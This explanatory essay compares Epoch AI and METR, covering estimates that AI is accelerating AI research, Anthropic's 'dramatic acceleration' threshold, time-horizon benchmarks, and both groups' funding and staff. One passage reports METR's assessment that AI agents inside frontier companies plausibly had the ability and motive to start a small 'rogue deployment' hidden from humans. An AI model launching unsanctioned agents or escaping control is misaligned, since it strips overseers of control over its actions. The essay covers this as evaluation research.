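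| Analysis | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR, across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| dprkay, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

The jump therefore explains part of the measured acceleration, but probably not all of it. A few more models should make the size of the remaining change clearer.

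### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

AECI measures how fast the models improved, but METR had to rely on its own judgment to explain why they were improving faster. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this very uncertain. On that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for about 0.2. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

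Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for this judgment are among the redacted parts. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report.

The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024 and continued after METR's report, offers a competing explanation. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 speed-up in the top ECI scores, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* connects with reasoning models, was a change at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress doubled once, at different times. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it benefited late from large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and AI agents helping its researchers may have had little to do with it.

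The Anthropic change is visible in the public index, so it isn't just a quirk of Anthropic's private benchmarks. This favors Nostalgebraist's account, which also fits METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. But the account doesn't rule out METR's claim about the present. The original boost may have faded while AI's help grew, and the trend line would then look much the same under either explanation. METR saw evidence that might distinguish the two explanations, but readers can't check it.

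#### What a doubling would require

Cotra explained that if AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Progress comes from larger amounts of training compute as well as better algorithms. If each contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To raise the total to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms must contribute three units, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra put the required speedup in algorithms at roughly two to three times.

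Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that it matters as much as their labour, and used a simple economic model in which output grows with the square root of each. In that model, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she raised her estimate to about ten times.

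In informal reports, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra found this surprisingly close to her own figure, but called hers very uncertain. Her figure depends heavily on the relative importance of experiments and labour, which she assumed rather than measured. It is also an estimate of the speed-up a doubling would require, so it can't confirm that AI caused one.

#### The threshold for dramatic acceleration

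The exact size of the change matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at that level.

In July 2026, Anthropic said that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgment. In August, the company's public risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure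 above two plausible.

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

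By early November, Anthropic had said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is exactly two. Cotra thought it had already met it. METR's data can't settle this, because the estimate could plausibly be 1.3 or 3. That uncertainty makes the threshold hard to apply and gives the company a lot of room to choose which side of it to report.

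### Longer tasks and a second index

METR's own chart could not have provided this evidence, because its measurements were reliable only up to 16 hours and METR had not published horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The capability update of 20 November introduced a new task set, TH2, which includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

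With the update, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about sevenfold at the 4.3 months METR had estimated in January. A change of tasks could account for a difference this small, so it is weak evidence of a further speed-up. The new estimate does suggest that the rapid growth continued on tasks a program can check.

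Kinniment and colleagues devote one appendix to estimating task difficulty and collecting human baselines, and another to diagnostics for the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended such diagnostics for task sets with new, longer tasks.

The update also includes a separate index, MCI, with its own statistical model. METR now has both an index and a time horizon, just as Epoch AI lists time horizons alongside its index. If the two measures disagree about a model, there may be a problem with the tasks or the human times, but agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the measures use different data.

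### Tasks that need judgment

Some of the open-ended tasks test skills that models would need to automate researchers' work. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff scored. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

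Companies can't easily use reinforcement learning to improve such work, because nobody can quickly tell, for example, whether a new research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI, welcomed the new tasks. The results didn't surprise him, and he said much more work was needed.

The evaluation-design result is striking because METR's staff design evaluations themselves and are good judges of what they would use. But like ARC Evals' early pass-or-fail tests, it doesn't show how close the models came. Grading partly useful designs on a scale would give more warning, though staff would have to agree on how to grade them.

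These results also limit what AECI can show about AI research. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks while their judgment improves more slowly. AI could still speed up research, because people can choose the experiments and leave the programming to AI, but people's decisions would eventually delay the work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

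### Naam's objection

The day after the capability update, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that trends based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Using 80% horizons, he compared those trends with new figures from OpenAI and Google on the companies' internal tasks.

Naam calculated a benchmark figure using an extrapolation that converts ECI scores into METR time horizons. This gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. So the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

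The largest ratios partly come from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an estimate, not a METR measurement, and 26.7 hours is well above the 16 hours at which METR considered its old task set unreliable. Still, errors in the human times are unlikely to explain a 33-fold gap, because ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of only 2.3.

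More likely, the figures describe different kinds of work. METR's contractors, who were new to its software, had taken 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in it. If OpenAI and Google count the time their own experienced staff would need, that alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. This correction is rough because the comparison between contractors and maintainers used only five problems.

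Real work is also less tidy. METR says agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR also expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several powers of ten, so a 33-fold gap is within that range.

Naam also replies to the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Such tasks matter a lot at an 80% success rate. If 15% of tasks can't be done, perhaps because the request is missing vital information, a model must complete 94% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. This raises the required odds from 4:1 to 16:1. If the slope of METR's curve is 1, the measured horizon falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon at all.

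Naam is right that a 26-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean people can hand over three days of office work, and METR gives the same warning about its own chart. A more serious challenge to the trend is his report that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. METR's earlier study, by contrast, had found similar rates of improvement on tidy and messy tasks.

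Four months is a short test, since METR's trend predicts only about one doubling in that time. Employees may also give models harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. To check this, OpenAI or Google could keep a fixed sample of real tasks and test each new model on it for a year. If METR's trend holds, the horizon on those tasks should grow about tenfold.

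## What moved each group: stated reasons, money and people

Naam could criticise both groups' charts with one calculation because Epoch AI's scores convert fairly well into METR's time horizons. But the groups give different reasons for their measurements. Epoch AI says it wants to inform everyone from a neutral position, while METR says it wants to help the world avoid catastrophe. Their funding and their staff's careers can help show whether those reasons explain what each group built.

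### What each group says it is for

Epoch AI said in its 2022 founding announcement that it aimed to clarify when and how developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. By June 2025, when it published Sevilla's essay *What is Epoch?*, its mission was to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. Sevilla argued that a few people close to the technology would otherwise hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers would get only some of it, and late.

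He also explained that Epoch AI is neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society, a question its staff disagree about. It makes no official policy recommendations. It will work on projects that might speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose is to inform the public.

Sevilla applied the same test to benchmarks, saying that Epoch AI builds one mainly if it will improve public understanding of AI's progress. In its plans for 2025, Epoch AI had already called the trend in benchmark results "the most important leading indicator of AI impact" and the growth of training compute the most important driver of AI advances in the past decade. It was therefore adding benchmarks to measure the results of AI development while continuing to track compute as a cause.

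METR says its mission is to find and publish evidence about AI's abilities, risks and safeguards "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Barnes told Filan that her group really wanted to know whether a given AI could cause catastrophic harm. METR also tries to be neutral, but in a narrower sense. It takes a position on which outcome to avoid, but Barnes told 80,000 Hours that it aims to give expert technical advice and leaves political campaigning to others.

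METR's methods fit this purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called tracking the acceleration of AI research "a top priority". METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on their own projects, some with AI tools and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the developers believed AI was making them faster. METR also gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review.

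METR thought such trials might give early warning of automated research, so it began a larger one with about 40 developers. By February 2026 it considered the method unreliable. Some developers had declined to take part, or had withheld tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) describes alternatives, such as analysing records of what coding agents do. METR evidently isn't committed to any one way of measuring AI progress, including its well-known trend line.

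By late 2025, METR worked mainly on capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. It intended each to inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). METR combined all three in the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

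In the report, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Its evidence on capabilities included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used agents.

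MirrorCode was part of that evidence, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). Epoch AI publishes MirrorCode scores on a public leaderboard for comparing models, while METR used the results to help judge whether agents could escape control. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index also has a second use. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Epoch AI that his company applies it to internal models and is working on a version that forecasts dangerous capabilities. The groups' stated purposes therefore explain how each uses test results, but the same test can serve both purposes.

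### Who pays Epoch AI

Epoch AI's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those from Coefficient Giving add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022. A single grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million of that, more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025. The other listed donations with published amounts total about $2.2 million.

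Open Philanthropy funds Epoch AI as part of its work on AI risk. Its description of a $4.1 million grant, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, places the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, told Epoch AI that the funder often uses numbers from the group's reports to analyze when advanced AI will arrive, and that this analysis affects its grants.

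None of this shows that Coefficient Giving influences Epoch AI's findings. A funder worried about catastrophe has good reason to want accurate forecasts. Coefficient Giving also gave about $44 million without tying it to a particular project, which lets Epoch AI choose its own. But Epoch AI depends heavily on this one donor, and its neutrality would be easier to trust if more of its money came from people who disagree with that donor.

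Epoch AI also does paid work, including for the companies whose models it ranks. The table shows its listed engagements with developers of leading AI models and with METR.

| Client | Years | Work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024/25 | Developing FrontierMath |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Audit of FrontierMath's data, and a verifier for Open Problems |
| Google DeepMind | 2024/25 | Joint report |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Model evaluations |
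| Google DeepMind | 2026 | Testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath |
| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Small pilot for a new benchmark |
| METR | 2025 | Building a software engineering benchmark |

Other clients include the EU's AI Office, the investment firm Sequoia Capital and Britain's science and technology department.

Epoch AI doesn't list what these clients paid, and its yearly totals allow only a rough estimate. In 2024 it raised $7 million from donors and clients together. The listed donations from that year come to about $4.2 million, which would leave up to $2.8 million for paid work and smaller gifts. The same subtraction for 2025 leaves only about $350,000 out of $10.3 million. That seems too little to cover 13 commissions and a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size, since Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Epoch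 AI may spread large grants over several years in its accounts, which would make both estimates unreliable.

Epoch AI's safeguards are mostly about openness and control of its work. When it considers a client, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It promises to disclose sponsorship and access to data. After the FrontierMath dispute, it also promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to offer AI companies equal access to them. Some of its advice to governments stays private.

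Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that any gains would give it more to spend in scenarios where its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it gives the group a financial stake in the industry whose growth it forecasts.

### Who pays METR

METR takes no money from AI companies. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced this support alongside funding for the research institute RAND, whose work on evaluating AI focuses mainly on misuse by people. METR planned to develop tests of whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, and to help companies and governments run them.

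METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In late 2025, METR said each of its three lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total, about $15 million, would be three times what Epoch AI spent in 2025.

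METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes wrote in a series of forum posts, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such gifts below half of its funding. According to *Why donate?*, METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

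Barnes illustrated the danger of taking payment from AI companies with Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. Andersen stood to lose large fees if it displeased Enron. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that AI companies could instead pay into a common pool, so that an evaluator's income wouldn't depend on pleasing any one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already had a fund of roughly $10 million that might serve as a model.

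Other evaluators disagree about payment. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch AI's founders, left to start Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in more established industries. Payment could help evaluators compete for staff, which METR finds difficult, but it brings back the problem Barnes described.

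METR refuses AI companies' money but isn't fully independent of them, because they supply free tokens and access to unreleased models. Barnes listed free model access among METR's "conflicting incentives". METR could replace a lost donor, but if a company such as Anthropic withdrew access to its internal models after a harsh report, METR couldn't get that evidence elsewhere. No source shows that this risk has changed a finding.

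Access to models also brings secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for sensitive information, in a policy that covers METR's relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as its access to models. Epoch AI has been warier of confidentiality agreements. In 2025 it was considering whether to test models before their release, but worried that such agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

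#### Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks

Neither Epoch AI nor METR lists a grant from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents. Such a grant could have drawn both groups towards similar work. The only grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that Epoch AI labels as benchmark funding is $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. METR doesn't name the funder among its supporters under either name.

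The funder lists don't rule out an indirect effect. METR thanks "many others" without naming them, and Epoch AI could have spent general support on benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund appear on both lists, but their listed gifts to Epoch AI began in December 2025, long after it had started building tests.

### People who connect the groups

David Rein was the lead author of GPQA, a set of science questions that Epoch AI used when it opened its Benchmarking Hub. He later helped develop METR's time-horizon measure and then worked with Epoch AI's staff on the MirrorCode test. Epoch AI also planned to add METR's RE-Bench to the hub in 2025. So the groups were already using, or planning to use, each other's kind of work before they built MirrorCode together.

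Ajeya Cotra has held roles at both Epoch AI and METR. In January 2026, Epoch AI named her as one of its four board members, with Tom Davidson, Sevilla and María de la Lama. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that she now worked at METR. An April version of Epoch AI's team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, still listed her with the other three.

The two roles may have overlapped, or the page may have been out of date. If they overlapped, a METR employee was helping to govern an organisation that METR was paying to build MirrorCode. That would be a conflict of interest worth managing, but it wouldn't explain how the project began, since METR had started funding it in 2025.

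Jean-Stanislas Denain also moved from Epoch AI to METR. He co-authored the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the April page listed him as a senior researcher at Epoch AI. By November 2026, METR listed him on its technical staff. METR published its own capability index that month, but none of the sources links him to it, and METR could have taken the idea from the published paper.

These moves make it easier for ideas to spread, but they came too late to explain the original changes. METR published its trend line a year before Cotra announced her move, and Epoch AI was building tests well before either move.

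### The departures to Mechanize

In 2025 several Epoch AI researchers left to start Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. A training environment gives a model a task and scores the result automatically, so developers can train the model by rewarding success. A benchmark also needs a task and a scoring rule, so people who can build good tests can also build tools that make AI more capable.

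Sevilla counted four departures: Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder and the associate director, and three other employees. Other accounts often mention only three. One reader objected under the copy of Sevilla's essay that Epoch AI posted on LessWrong. Epoch AI believes that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, but three of its own staff, who knew far more than most readers, had made what the reader considered "an incredibly bad decision".

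The objection doesn't refute Sevilla's claim, which was about averages, because a few people's choices are little evidence of how good data affects everyone else. But information helps people pursue the goals they already have. Someone who wants to automate work can use the same forecasts as someone who wants to slow AI down, so an organisation that informs everyone has to accept that it will help both.

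The departures also matter to donors. Someone who gave to Epoch AI to reduce the risks of AI may have helped pay for expertise that departing staff later used to speed up automation. Whether that donor can fairly complain depends on what Epoch AI had promised, and it was less explicit about its neutrality in 2022 than in 2025.

Sevilla had already discussed the departures in the essay. He wrote that Epoch AI is not a company incubator, and that it employs people with different beliefs about AI and parts with them when their plans no longer match its mission. He pointed out that Hobbhahn had left to found an AI safety organisation based on very different beliefs from those behind Mechanize. He added that if former staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch AI, the group might negotiate a deal at a fair price.

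Epoch AI's work on tests didn't depend on Besiroglu and the others who left, whatever their motives. After they left, it released its capabilities index, began the Open Problems collection and built MirrorCode. Because Besiroglu was the first named author of the post that announced FrontierMath, a critic might suspect that Epoch AI's interest in tests was always partly commercial, but this later work counts against that.

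### Which explanation fits?

A change of purpose explains little of why either group came to do both kinds of work. Predicting when a capability will arrive requires a way to tell that it has arrived, so measuring models fits Epoch AI's founding question, even though its first plan didn't include tests. METR changed its main threat model from models replicating themselves to models doing AI research, but it still wanted to warn of catastrophe.

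Epoch AI may now be moving closer to METR's concerns. In 2026 it advertised for an engineer to build cybersecurity benchmarks, keep AI from escaping its test systems, and use threat modelling to help choose its tests, according to Epoch AI's *Join us in understanding the path of AI*. ARC Evals began with the same kind of work. But one job advertisement is weak evidence, and a group can study a danger without taking a position on what anyone should do about it.

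There is better evidence of a plan at METR than at Epoch AI. The internal slide from 2023, with its unnamed vertical axis, shows that METR staff wanted a trend line about two years before they published one. But the team had started with pass-or-fail tests in 2022, so the plan doesn't go back to the beginning. No similar evidence has come to light for Epoch AI. Sevilla wrote that the group changes its focus "fairly often" to follow new trends and opportunities, which suggests that it had no fixed plan to build benchmarks.

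Demand and funding explain more of what happened at Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Google DeepMind commissioned the research that led to the capabilities index, and METR paid for MirrorCode. According to *Work with our experts*, Epoch AI now offers benchmark development as a service. Sevilla acknowledged that partnerships subsidise the group's public work and help it find urgent projects.

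Epoch AI was already comparing compute with performance before OpenAI paid for anything, and it had a FrontierMath pilot under way before OpenAI agreed to pay for the full benchmark. It had also received nearly $7 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2023 and another $4.1 million a year later, so it probably didn't need a client to survive. Clients therefore probably affected which tests Epoch AI built, and how soon, more than whether it built tests at all.

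Outside demand seems to have drawn METR away from tracking trends. Companies wanted tests of particular models, and Barnes told 80,000 Hours that METR hoped to get out of a "somewhat reactive mode" of doing evaluations on request. METR had already said that its top priority was the science of evaluations and that it didn't need to be an auditor to succeed.

By the time the Audacious Project's support came, five months before the time-horizon paper, METR had already spent researcher-years timing people on tasks. The money may have helped METR finish the work, but it can't have been why METR started. Barnes said a shortage of skilled staff held METR back more than a shortage of money, though more funding would have let it pay higher salaries and attract more people.

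A more practical explanation, which fits both groups, is that neither could fully answer its own questions with its first methods. Epoch AI could show how much computing power went into a model but not what the model could do. When ARC Evals found that a model had failed a test, it still could not tell how soon a later model would pass.

Before the time-horizon paper appeared, Barnes, of METR, mentioned Epoch AI's graph of benchmarks that models had quickly saturated and asked what such scores meant in the real world. She said a model could get a very high score on competition programming and still fail at a simple task in her own job. People's impressions of usefulness were closer to real work but hard to turn into a trend. METR timed people as they worked to get a scale that was meaningful and measurable.

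This explanation is an inference from what the groups built and when, supported by Barnes's remarks and Epoch AI's plans for 2025. The other explanations could also be true, because a group can notice a gap long before it has the staff or money to fill it.

| | Epoch AI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Records of the computing power behind AI models | Pass-or-fail tests for dangerous abilities |
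| Missing piece | What models could do with that computing power | How close models were to danger, and how fast they were approaching it |
| New instrument | FrontierMath, the Benchmarking Hub and the Epoch Capabilities Index | The time horizon |
| Payer | Mainly Coefficient Giving, plus AI companies and other clients | Independent donors, with free tokens and model access from AI companies |
| Intended user | Anyone who needs to understand AI, whatever their view of it | The public, governments and companies that need warning of catastrophic risk |
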